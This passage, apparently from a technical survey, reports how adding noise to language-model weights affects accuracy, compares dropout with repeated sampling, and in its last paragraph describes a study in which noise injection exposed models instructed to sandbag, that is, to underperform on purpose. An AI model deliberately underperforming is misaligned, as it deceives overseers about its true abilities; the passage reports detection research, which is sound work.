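| Llama-2-7B | 71.6 | 76.1 | 74.0 | 75.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 77.2 | 79.3 | 73.4 | 75.1 |

Noise raised scores by 2 to 7 points on the maths problems and by at most 2 on the trivia questions. Part of the gain depends on tuning, because Liu and colleagues used validation data to choose the amount of noise separately for each model and dataset. With one setting for all the datasets, Llama-3.2-3B's maths score was 79.9 instead of 82.7. Choosing tokens more randomly doesn't seem to have the same effect as noise. In one model, the score stopped improving as they increased that randomness, but rose again when they added noise inside the network.

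This supports varying the network as well as sampling from it, at least in models of up to 13 billion weights. It doesn't show that dropout would work as well, because Liu and colleagues measured only how much dropout reduced accuracy, not how well it detected errors. Researchers have used Monte Carlo dropout for longer in machine translation, where the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes other methods that compared favourably with it and were considerably faster. For large language models, repeated sampling is the safer starting point until someone compares it directly with dropout.

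### Noise that improves performance

Random noise can also reveal abilities that a model has been told to hide. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added increasing noise to the weights of models told to answer badly, and the models' scores often rose before they fell. On school science questions, the best noisy version of Phi-3-medium scored about ten times as high as the version without noise, but only 1.03 times as high when the model was told to do its best. The noise probably disrupts the deliberate underperformance before it destroys the ability. These experiments changed the weights directly, so dropout might not have the same effect.
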